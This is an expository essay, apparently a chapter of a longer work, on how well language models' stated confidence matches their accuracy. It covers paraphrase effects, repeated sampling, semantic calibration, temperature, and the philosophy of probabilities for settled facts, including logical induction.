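| Probe that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For all ten methods on PopQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, robustness was between 0.89 and 0.99 and stability was between 0.92 and 1.00. Sensitivity was never above 0.25. The probe that uses only the question is the real counterpart of the simulation's 1 − d method. It has the lowest ECE in the table but cannot distinguish one answer to a question from another.

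The low sensitivity is a weakness, but the score measures it only roughly, because any difference raises the score, even one in the wrong direction. The random method in the simulation scores 0.18, higher than most of the real methods. The definition also requires a gap between any two answers that differ in meaning, even if both are wrong. A model that gave 0.02 to a melting point of 200 °C and 0.02 to one of 300 °C would fail, although nothing is wrong with those numbers.

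The high robustness is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it is an average. If the two wordings in the first table counted as two instructions, that model would score 0.925 despite a conflict on half of its questions. More importantly, Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction, not the question, to avoid introducing ambiguity. Their instructions were also much alike, since each asked only for a short answer. Kim and Kang made a bigger change by adding a request for a probability, which greatly raised the token scores of the same answers.

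### What moves when the question is reworded

Stated confidence seems fairly steady when only the request for it changes. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two requests on 100 questions, one asking the model to "rate your confidence" and the other asking it to include a confidence score with its answer. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. But a correlation doesn't reflect uniform shifts, so it would have been 1 if the second request had lowered every score by 0.3. Confidence can also depend on who gave the answer. Kim and Kang cite a finding that a chat model is more confident in its own answer than in the same answer when the prompt attributes it to the user.

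Rewording the question itself has clearer effects. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a model select a set of options for each multiple-choice question, meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They used the original wordings to set the probability an option needed for inclusion. On medical exam questions, the sets from one method based on the model's own probabilities contained the right answer 90.5% of the time with the original wordings, but 85.0% of the time after another model reworded the test questions.

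Rewording can also change how often the model is right. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording lowered the accuracy of two small models on school science questions by 6 to 10 percentage points. This limits what paraphrase invariance can require. The claim that gallium melts at 29.8 °C is equally likely to be true however the question is worded, but the model may be less likely to answer correctly when the wording is unusual, and a forecast of its success should then be lower too. *RoParQ* (2025) blurs this distinction by using the phrase "inconsistent confidence" for a model that reliably answers only one or two of three wordings correctly, which is a fact about its answers rather than its confidence.

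Translation is a more drastic rewording, and Brom's confidence threshold for English requests did not carry over reliably to most of the other languages tested. But some apparent effects of language may come from the wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in several languages. GPT-3.5's economic score differed by 2.125 points between two languages with the official wording, but by only 0.031 with a paraphrased one. Within English, paraphrasing alone moved the scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points. These are changes in answers rather than confidence, but they show that comparing two languages requires more than one wording in each.

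A model's internal signal of whether an answer is right may be steadier under rewording than the confidence numbers it outputs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) took right and wrong answers to 817 questions and put each answer in five forms, for example by adding "To be precise" at the start. In the part of one model's internal states that best separated right answers from wrong ones, the variance between right and wrong answers was 17 times the variance between forms of the same answer. However, the rewordings were very mild, and they changed only the answers, not the questions.

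The most recent evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting coffee mugs in a picture, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the share of families that a model could get right exceeded the share it got right consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

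*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so the exam doesn't test paraphrasing alone. The makers also kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which makes failures more common than on easy questions in general. Still, the two figures show that "the probability that the model can answer this question" is ambiguous. For one of the top models, it is about 0.97 if "this question" means one prompt on one try, and about 0.86 if it means the whole family every time.

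### Averaging over paraphrases

An obvious remedy for conflicting confidences is to ask the question in several wordings and average the results. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) had already found that paraphrasing improved confidence estimates on multiple-choice questions. If the answer stays the same, simple algebra guarantees some improvement in the Brier score. Write c for the confidence after one wording, c̄ for the average over wordings, and Y for the outcome. Then, for each question,

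average of (c − Y)² = (c̄ − Y)² + variance of c across wordings.

The averaged confidence therefore has a lower Brier score than the typical single wording, by exactly the variance. In the first table, averaging gives 0.75 to each disputed question, and the Brier score falls from 0.165 to 0.154. But the ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, because the model is right on 100% of the questions with an average confidence of 0.9, 80% of those at 0.75 and 40% of those at 0.6. The developer would have to recalibrate the averages, which would lower the Brier score to 0.14.

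A related method counts answers instead of averaging scores. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six wordings, using 1,000 questions from each of two collections. Spreading the answers over wordings gave better uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy. Cox, Xu and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measured how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, which is not calibration. Their method also separates the variation among answers to the same wording from the variation between wordings. If a large share of the variation is between wordings, the model is responding to the phrasing and not only to the meaning.

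The way a question is reworded matters a great deal. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had small models reword science questions in four ways, ten times each, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. The table shows results for two of the models on the harder of two sets of school science questions. In the first row, the model answers once and that answer is assigned 100% confidence. The Brier scores add up the errors for every option, so they are higher than under the usual definition.

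| Way of rewording | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B Brier | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 0.258 | 0.517 | 48.3% | 0.517 |
| Use synonyms | 61.9% | 0.120 | 0.512 | 35.2% | 0.193 |
| Change the structure | 55.5% | 0.125 | 0.571 | 38.1% | 0.263 |
| Rebuild the sentence | 52.5% | 0.102 | 0.592 | 39.0% | 0.287 |
| Add detail | 60.2% | 0.133 | 0.509 | 37.3% | 0.112 |

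Every kind of rewording reduced the ECE, but also reduced accuracy. For Mistral-7B, rebuilding the sentence gave the best ECE and the worst Brier score. For Llama-2-7B, the ECE was 0.112 or 0.287 depending on the kind of rewording. The 100% confidence used for comparison is also a weak baseline. The token probabilities from Mistral-7B's original answers had a Brier score of 0.503, slightly better than the score for any of the rewordings.

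Averaging a model's confidence over wordings introduces another reference class, the distribution over wordings, because the average depends on which wordings are included and how much each one counts. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in its gallium answer after plain wordings and 0.6 after formal ones. The average is 0.84 if 80% of the wordings are plain and 0.66 if 20% are. Cox and colleagues assume that all wordings are equally likely, but what this implies depends on how one counts wordings, such as whether "What's" and "What is" make two wordings or one. A developer could instead weight wordings by how often users type them, but would then have to decide which users to include.

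Nor does averaging guarantee paraphrase invariance. Suppose the program that generates paraphrases tends to keep the style of its input, so that a plain question yields 80% plain paraphrases and a formal one yields 20%. The two people who asked about gallium would then get averages of 0.84 and 0.66, which are closer than 0.9 and 0.6 but still different. To get the same average, they would need the same distribution of paraphrases from either starting point. Xin and colleagues state this as a formal condition,

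T(· | x′) = T(· | x),

where T(· | x) is the distribution of paraphrases of x, and x′ is any paraphrase that x can produce. Under this condition their guarantee survives the rewording of test questions, but they do not establish that real paraphrasing programs meet it. In their experiments, averaging the model's raw probabilities over six paraphrases made the selected options less stable. The number of options that entered or left the set after a rewording rose from 0.36 to 0.58 on average. With probabilities from a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal states, averaging reduced it from 0.20 to 0.17. Generating the paraphrases made the whole process 23 to 83 times slower than asking once.

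How to combine the results is a further choice. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) considers averaging a model's confidence over five wordings or counting how many wordings lead to the same answer. If the model's confidence in the answer 29.8 °C is 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 across the five wordings, and it gives a different answer only for the last, the average is 0.66 and the agreement is 0.8.

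### When do two wordings ask the same question?

All of these studies need a rule for when two wordings count as the same question. In practice, researchers often rely on the answer key. Xin and colleagues, for example, gave every generated paraphrase the same answer options and correct answer as the original. But sharing an answer key isn't enough, because "How many seasons are there in a year?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" are different questions with the same answer, "four".

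A stricter rule is based on truth conditions, the circumstances in which an answer would be true. Horses could have had six legs without any change to the seasons, so this rule counts those two questions as different. Cox and colleagues have something like this in mind when they treat the right answer as depending on a question's meaning rather than its words. Applying the rule takes judgment, because rewording a question can easily add content. One of Yang and colleagues' questions asks what part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The version with added detail mentions "enzyme secretion", which could steer a model toward the two options that mention enzymes and away from saliva, the right answer.

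The strictest rule also requires both wordings to give the reader the same information. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases can carry different amounts of information, and so rejects the common assumption that a model should give them similar probabilities because they mean the same thing. That argument is about the probability of a piece of text, so it applies more directly to token scores than to confidence in a claim. But it seems to apply to claims as well in a case involving names.

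In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an undiscovered element that he called eka-aluminium. Chemists found it a few years later and named it gallium. On a common view of names, "gallium melts at 29.8 °C" and "eka-aluminium melts at 29.8 °C" have the same truth conditions because they are about the same element. Yet a student who has never heard of eka-aluminium can reasonably be sure of the first claim and unsure of the second. Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892 with the morning star and the evening star, which people once didn't know were both Venus.

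A language model could be in the student's position. Suppose it answers equal numbers of questions with modern and obsolete names, and gets 90% of the modern ones and 60% of the obsolete ones right because it sometimes mistakes which substance an obsolete name refers to. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 are then calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.165. Forcing both to 0.75 would worsen the score to 0.1875. Averaging the same two confidences helped in the first table because the answers to both wordings were the same.

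The best reply to the argument from names is that only doubt about whether the names refer to the same thing can justify the difference. If they do, the two claims are both true or both false. They can differ in truth only if the names refer to different things. For anyone with consistent credences, therefore,

|credence in one claim − credence in the other| ≤ credence that the names refer to different things.

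If a model is 95% sure that eka-aluminium is gallium, its probabilities for the two claims can differ by at most 0.05. A gap of 0.3 would require at least a 30% credence that eka-aluminium and gallium are different substances. The same limit applies to logically equivalent statements in mathematics, where the equivalence itself can be hard to see, and to the two wordings of the gallium question. Few readers of English would doubt that "What is the melting point of gallium?" and "At what temperature does gallium melt?" mean the same thing, so there is almost no room for a gap.

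The limit holds for credences based on the same evidence, but a model sees different words in separate conversations, and those words may be evidence about the answer. This is one good argument for the strictest rule. Pres and colleagues want answers to stay the same when only the user's stated belief changes, because models tend to agree with users too readily. That is sensible when the user is guessing. But if a chemist asks the same question and adds that she has just measured the melting point at 32.1 °C, a model should probably become a little less confident in 29.8 °C, because her measurement is evidence.

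Neither excuse applies to the two plain wordings at the start, which are obviously the same question and contain no information about the answer. A user could put both wordings in one message and ask the model for a single confidence. That would remove the conflict, but the model could give either 0.9 or 0.6. In the first table, 80% of the answers to the disputed questions were correct, and the developer needed an answer key to find that out.

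## Asking one question many times

A model can give different answers to the gallium question even when the wording stays the same, because it normally draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Suppose a developer asks ten times and the model gives the correct answer, 29.8 °C, in seven runs and 32.1 °C in three. Its repeat success rate, the share of correct answers when a model answers the same question many times, is about 0.7.

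Asking a model the same question many times gives a frequency for that single question. If each run starts in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones, the runs are independent and each has the same probability of success. The earlier examples did not allow this. Nobody could release the same prisoner repeatedly to see how often he reoffended, and although Karl could retake his examination, each result changed his confidence for the next attempt.

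### Scoring a confidence against the rate

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define the rate as the probability that an answer drawn from a fixed model, given its full prompt, is correct. They estimate it by grading ten answers and taking the share that are right. This estimate is correct on average, but if the true rate is 0.7, it will typically be off by about 0.14.

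A developer can then compare the rate with the model's stated confidence. Pres and colleagues call this question-conditioned calibration. Before answering, the model states a probability q that it will be right. It then answers N times, and aᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not. The model's score is

score(q, (1/N) Σ aᵢ),

where "score" is a rule, such as squared error, that gives the model no reason to misstate q. A model that says 0.9 and is right seven times in ten has a squared error of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

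With only one answer, the error would average 0.25, because the randomness of the model's answers would add 0.21 whatever the value of q. Repeated answers remove this part and leave the 0.04 due to the stated confidence. They also distinguish the chance world from the fixed world, which one outcome per question could not do. But someone still has to know the melting point of gallium to grade the answers, as Pres and colleagues point out.

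### Training a model to predict its own rate

Training a model to predict whether it knows an answer goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They trained an extra output on the model to predict the label from the question alone. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other tasks, where they were mostly too low.

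A later paper, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), predicts the same success rate from the model's internal activations before the model writes anything. Asking a model to predict its own success works less well. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 Python tasks it would solve.

Li and colleagues also vary the evidence that accompanies a question. In one of their cases, a two-day-old boy is vomiting and has not passed stool, and the correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease. The table shows how often a 9-billion-parameter model gave that diagnosis in ten tries, and its confidence before and after they trained it to predict such rates.

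| Evidence in the prompt | Repeat success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

After training, the confidence rises sharply when the biopsy settles the diagnosis, though the confidence of 0.50 given the history alone is still far too high. Ordinary calibration would not require any rise. The average rate over the five rows is 0.60, and a model that gave every case its own average would be perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence for this boy would be 0.40 too high before the tests and 0.40 too low after the biopsy.

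A model can predict its own success rate well without any special access to itself. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the success rates of a different model, Kimi K2.6, without showing it any of Kimi's answers. On all three datasets, Qwen's Brier score was at least as good as that of Kimi trained to predict its own success rates.

### Confidence before and after an answer

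The 0.7 for gallium is the right confidence before the model answers. Once it has answered, the confidence should apply to that particular answer, and would ideally be 1 for 29.8 °C and 0 for 32.1 °C. Someone who gave 0.7 to each of the ten answers would have a Brier score of 0.21. If they could partly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and gave 0.9 to 29.8 °C and 0.3 to 32.1 °C, their score would improve to 0.034.

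CALIBER, the training method of Finlay and colleagues, makes a model state both numbers, one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after its answer. During training, the model tries each problem 32 times. The reward for the first confidence depends on its squared distance from the share of the 32 answers that were right. The reward for the second depends on its squared distance from 1 if that particular answer was right, or from 0 if it was wrong.

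One of their examples shows why the two can differ. A problem says that one person has flu, that 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and asks how many people each person infected per round. The 7-billion-parameter model began with a confidence of 0.8. It set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, guessed 14, and lowered its confidence to 0.3. (The answer is 13, since 14 × 14 = 196.)

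On mathematics problems like those used in training, this model's second confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asked for only one confidence. To test whether the targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped. The table gives the ECE of the confidence after answering.

| Questions | 7B, CALIBER | 7B, swapped | 30B, CALIBER | 30B, swapped |
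|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Swapping made the ECE worse in seven of the eight comparisons, probably only because it rewarded the second confidence for matching the success rate. That teaches the model to rate the question when it should be rating the answer. The other half of the swap rewards the first confidence for matching a single outcome, which is noisy, but the best number to give is still the success rate because that is the average outcome.

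These scores don't measure the model's confidence before answering, which did badly outside mathematics. On SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter model's confidence before answering averaged 0.88 whether or not it went on to answer correctly, and only about 5% of its answers were right. Its confidence after answering averaged about 0.45. A consistent forecaster's confidence beforehand should equal the average of the confidences it expects to have afterwards, so it would not start at 0.88 if it could expect to drop to 0.45.

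### Agreement among answers as confidence

A developer without an answer key can use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. A model is semantically calibrated if the largest group's answer is right on 70% of the questions where that group has a 70% share, and likewise for every other share.

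The confidence comes from how often answers to one question agree, but testing its calibration still requires many questions. Agreement also differs from the repeat success rate, which is the share of repeated answers that are right. If 70% of the answers to a question agree, the success rate is 70% when the most common answer is right and at most 30% when it is wrong. For a semantically calibrated model, the most common answer to such questions is right 70% of the time, so a single new answer is right between 49% and 58% of the time.

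Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. This is surprising because nobody trained them to make their answers agree at the right rate.

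The proposed explanation starts from what a base model learns to minimize, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions the leading answer has a share of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. The model could scale down every wording of the leading answer until their share was 0.6, and scale up everything else to match. Its average loss would fall by

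0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question how likely it is to give each answer, because it has to start adjusting the probabilities at the first token. They have proved only weaker versions of the last two steps, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

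It does predict where calibration should fail. Developers turn base models into assistants using reinforcement learning and similar methods, which reward preferred answers instead of minimizing this loss. Most of the assistants tested were overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between answers.

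Calibration should also fail when a model reasons step by step, because it can't predict its final answer before it starts reasoning. Base models that reasoned about school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on predicted them poorly, the model tended to be badly calibrated. Most people use models that have had the additional training and often reason before answering, so the good results for base models may not apply to the models people use.

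### Temperature and the prompt

Developers can make a model's answers more or less varied with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the model draws a token with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the token's probability at temperature 1. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of two questions. Each answer is one token long, and at temperature 1 the two answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The more likely answer is right on question A and wrong on question B.

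| Temperature | Agreement on both questions | Success rate on A | Success rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The average success rate is 0.5 at every temperature, but each question's rate changes with temperature, and near zero it is almost 1 for A and almost 0 for B. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real model. Agreement fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. Agreement was therefore much too high as a confidence at the lowest temperature and slightly too low at the highest.

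A developer can choose a temperature at which the average agreement among repeated answers matches average accuracy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) does this with five labeled examples, for models that answer questions about another model's internal states. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across models. But the examples come from a particular distribution of questions, and a different distribution could require a different temperature.

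Success rates seem less sensitive to temperature than agreement does. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared three temperatures for each of three models and found that success rates were stable for whole datasets and broadly similar for individual questions. Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple word problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten tries and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the insertion would not change their answer.

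The length of the reasoning matters too, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives each question a separate success probability for each token limit. The rate for gallium is thus a conditional probability of the kind Hájek describes, given a model, a prompt, a temperature and a token limit. These conditions are easier to handle than Alfred's scouting and nationality, because a developer can fix all of them and run the model again. But a user who has been chatting about metals for an hour has a different prompt from the one the developer tested.

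### Errors that never vary

Suppose the model answered 32.1 °C every time. Its agreement would be 1 and its success rate 0, however many times it was asked. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. A model with a success rate of 0.18 would still fail 15 times in a row about 5% of the time, so such a run does not prove that the model can never answer correctly. But a user who sees only the answers would have no sign that they are wrong.

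Consistent errors are common on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The paper itself finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. High agreement can therefore be weaker evidence of correctness for the models that reason most.

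A low success rate can mislead in the opposite direction. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked numbers at random would be right 74% of the time without knowing what "composite" means. Another model might know which numbers are composite and still get the same rate because it often misread the request. The rate describes how a model responds to a prompt but doesn't show why. It also doesn't describe the fact being asked about, since gallium's melting point stays the same even if a model gives it as 29.8 °C in only seven answers out of ten.

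### Repeated answers from people

The answer frequencies for one question can also come from people. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that have several plausible answers, such as what is causing a patient's symptoms. If 70% of the doctors asked suggest eczema and 30% psoriasis, the model should generate "eczema" with probability 0.7 and "psoriasis" with probability 0.3. The method is "one-shot" because it uses answers to only one question, although many people may have supplied them.

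Their program, SoftEdit, learns a small change to the model's final layer. The change brings the probability of each answer's first token to its target and makes the rest of the answer follow reliably. SoftEdit stores the change and reuses it when a new question is close enough to the original in the model's internal representation. Reusing it carries some risk, because Qiu and colleagues found that people can give very different answers to very similar questions, so they also train the change to lose its effect when a prompt clearly favors one answer. In tests on six models, SoftEdit matched people's answers on new questions better than existing editing methods adapted to the same task.

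In question-conditioned calibration, a confidence of 0.7 is right if 70% of the model's answers to the question are correct. In one-shot calibration, 0.7 is right if 70% of people give that answer, whether or not it is correct. Almost everyone wrongly thinks that New York is farther north than Rome, so a model calibrated to the general public would almost always say New York, while one calibrated to geographers would usually say Rome.

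## Intermediate confidence when the answer is already settled

Most questions that people put to language models have fixed answers, such as the melting point of gallium or the year the Suez Canal opened. If the claim that gallium melts at 29.8 °C has an objective chance of being true, that chance is already 1. A confidence of 0.7 that a weighted coin will land heads can match an objective chance, but a confidence of 0.7 in a fixed answer can't, so it must mean something else.

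Intermediate confidence about a settled question often reflects missing information. Someone who has never read about a canal will not discover its opening date by thinking harder. But in mathematics, people can have all the information they need and still be unsure, because they haven't worked out what follows from it.

### Facts about the past

Two of Dawid's examples of probabilities in public life are about things that were already true or false when someone stated the probability. In May 2011, three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, President Barack Obama said in an interview that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a probability of at least 95% that human influence was the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century.

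Few people find such numbers strange, and most accounts of probability allow them. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, for example, a prediction can concern something already settled, as long as the predictor lacks access to the outcome. A historian who doesn't know when the canal opened is then in the same position as a forecaster who doesn't know whether it will rain.

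Dawid's more specific defense is that a valid forecast depends on the information base. If the base for the 1,000 questions about dates records only whether each event is well known, 0.9 is the valid confidence for the answer about the canal. Adding the answer key changes the valid confidence to 1, but 0.9 is still valid for the smaller base. Someone who believes the world is fully determined can therefore still use probabilities between 0 and 1, as long as they don't know the circumstances that determine the outcome.

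He adds that if the more detailed information is unavailable, there is nothing to gain by speculating about the forecasts it would support. But anyone who has it should use it instead of a cruder average.

It is hard to say whether a language model meets this condition. Its training text almost certainly gave the canal's opening date many times. If that text is the information base, the only valid confidence in "1869" is 1, but if the base is only what the model can retrieve while writing one reply, 0.7 may be valid. In the second case, the model is a little like a person with a name on the tip of their tongue, who has the name in memory but can't recall it.

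### A distant digit of pi

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Most people would give it a probability of 0.1, yet the definition of pi fixes the digit, and an ordinary laptop can compute it in moments. Once it has been computed, the probability should be 1 or 0, although nobody has observed anything new about the outside world.

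The 0.1 is sensible partly because it equals the average of the two possible later values, weighted by their probabilities (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1), so the person does not expect the calculation to raise or lower their confidence on average. It also looks calibrated. Exactly one of the ten claims "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is true, so if each gets 0.1, a tenth of them are right. But this is only weak support for the 0.1, because the same would hold for any ten claims of which exactly one is true, even if there were overwhelming evidence for one of them.

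A forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.1 that the next digit of pi is a 7 fails Dawid's strictest calibration test, because a short program can select exactly the positions where the digit is a 7. Only forecasts that approach 0 and 1 can pass. Dawid's defense of intermediate probabilities, as it stands, therefore does not extend to the digits of pi.

The test would extend to the digits of pi if the tester had limited computing time. Nobody knows a way to compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit with any computer that could exist. A tester with little time to select among such digits would probably find no group in which 7s were more common than one in ten, so a probability of 0.1 for a 7 would pass. What counts as "all the information" then depends on how much the forecaster and the tester can calculate, as well as on what they know.

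### Why standard probability leaves no room for doubt

Standard probability theory has no such limit. One of its rules is that if A logically implies B, then

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then the claim that it is a 7 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, and 1 + 1 = 2 has probability 1, so the claim must also have probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives probability 1 to the claim that it isn't, and 0 to the claim that it is. A confidence of 0.1 is incoherent in both cases, and so is a confidence of 0.7 in any statement that someone could prove. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because probability theory describes a person who already knows every logical consequence of what they know.

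Suppose a woman will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Anyone who computes the digit can take her money without risk. If it is a 7, they buy the ticket and gain 90 cents, and if not, they sell it to her and gain 10 cents. Someone who has peeked at a tossed coin could do the same to a person offering even odds. But under standard theory, only the woman's odds are faulty, because her loss follows from logic alone, while the other person's depends on how the coin landed.

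Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, thought the theory was too demanding. A person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The problem affects the natural sciences too. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity gives the right rate, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that standard probability theory has trouble explaining why. The observation was old, so it could no longer raise anyone's confidence. Einstein discovered that his theory implied the observation, but this is a logical fact, and a logically omniscient person would already have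 been certain of it.

### Probabilities for people who have not finished thinking

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that coherence should depend on what a person actually knows. On his account, a claim is possible for someone unless they know it to be false. They can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they have never put the two together. The woman with the ticket may therefore give a probability of 0.1 to the digit being 7 until she computes it. But if she knows that any number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, she cannot coherently give a number a higher probability of being divisible by 6 than by 3.

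I. J. Good, a British statistician, had recognized the problem by 1950. He later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic", and his favorite illustration was chess. A player may think that a move has a 60% chance of winning, analyze it for ten minutes and raise this to 90%, although no piece has moved. Good's idea also applies to the digit of pi. The dynamic probability that it has a given value is 0.1 before the computation and 1 or 0 afterwards.

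In 2004, Haim Gaifman gave a more formal treatment, in which he assigned probabilities to a limited collection of sentences and required them to respect only the logical connections that a limited amount of reasoning within the collection would reveal. A theorem can then have a probability below 1 if its proof needs sentences from outside the collection. Someone who enlarges the collection enough to include the proof must revise the probability. A mathematical claim's probability is therefore relative to a collection of sentences, much as Dawid's valid forecasts are relative to an information base.

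These proposals allow a probability of 0.1 but give little reason to choose it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule until someone has proved the implication doesn't settle which probability to use in the meantime. On Hacking's account, a person who assigned 0.6 to the digit being 7 and spread the other 0.4 over the remaining digits would be just as coherent.

A natural answer is to use the rate at which similar claims are true. This gives 0.1 for the digit of pi, and sometimes a less obvious number. In 1980, Michael Rabin published a test that uses randomly chosen numbers to check whether a large odd number is prime. A prime always passes, and a composite number has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each round. About one in 115 odd numbers with 100 digits is prime. Suppose someone picks such a number at random and it passes five rounds. There are about 114 composites for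 every prime, and each has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all five rounds, so on average at most about 0.11 composites pass for every prime that does. At least about 90% of the numbers that pass are therefore prime, and 0.9 is a reasonable minimum confidence that this one is prime.

But the claim "this number is prime" is as settled as the digit of pi, and the 0.9 belongs to the reference class of randomly chosen odd 100-digit numbers that pass five rounds of testing. If a colleague made the number by multiplying two large primes, it belongs to a class that contains no primes. So the reference class problem arises even in mathematics, where the definition of each case fully determines it.

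### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues start from a market instead of a reference class. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day a reasoner announces a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. A slow deductive process publishes theorems, like a community of mathematicians adding computer-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner's task is to get the prices roughly right before the proofs appear.

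A trader is a program that takes the prices so far as input and outputs what to buy and sell. The number of steps it takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. The possible gains and losses at each stage are those under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

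Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks only the money spent before the proof appears. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's gains grow without limit and the prices violate the criterion. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. For example, the axioms may imply that at least one of two statements is true without determining which. If the statements are priced at 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

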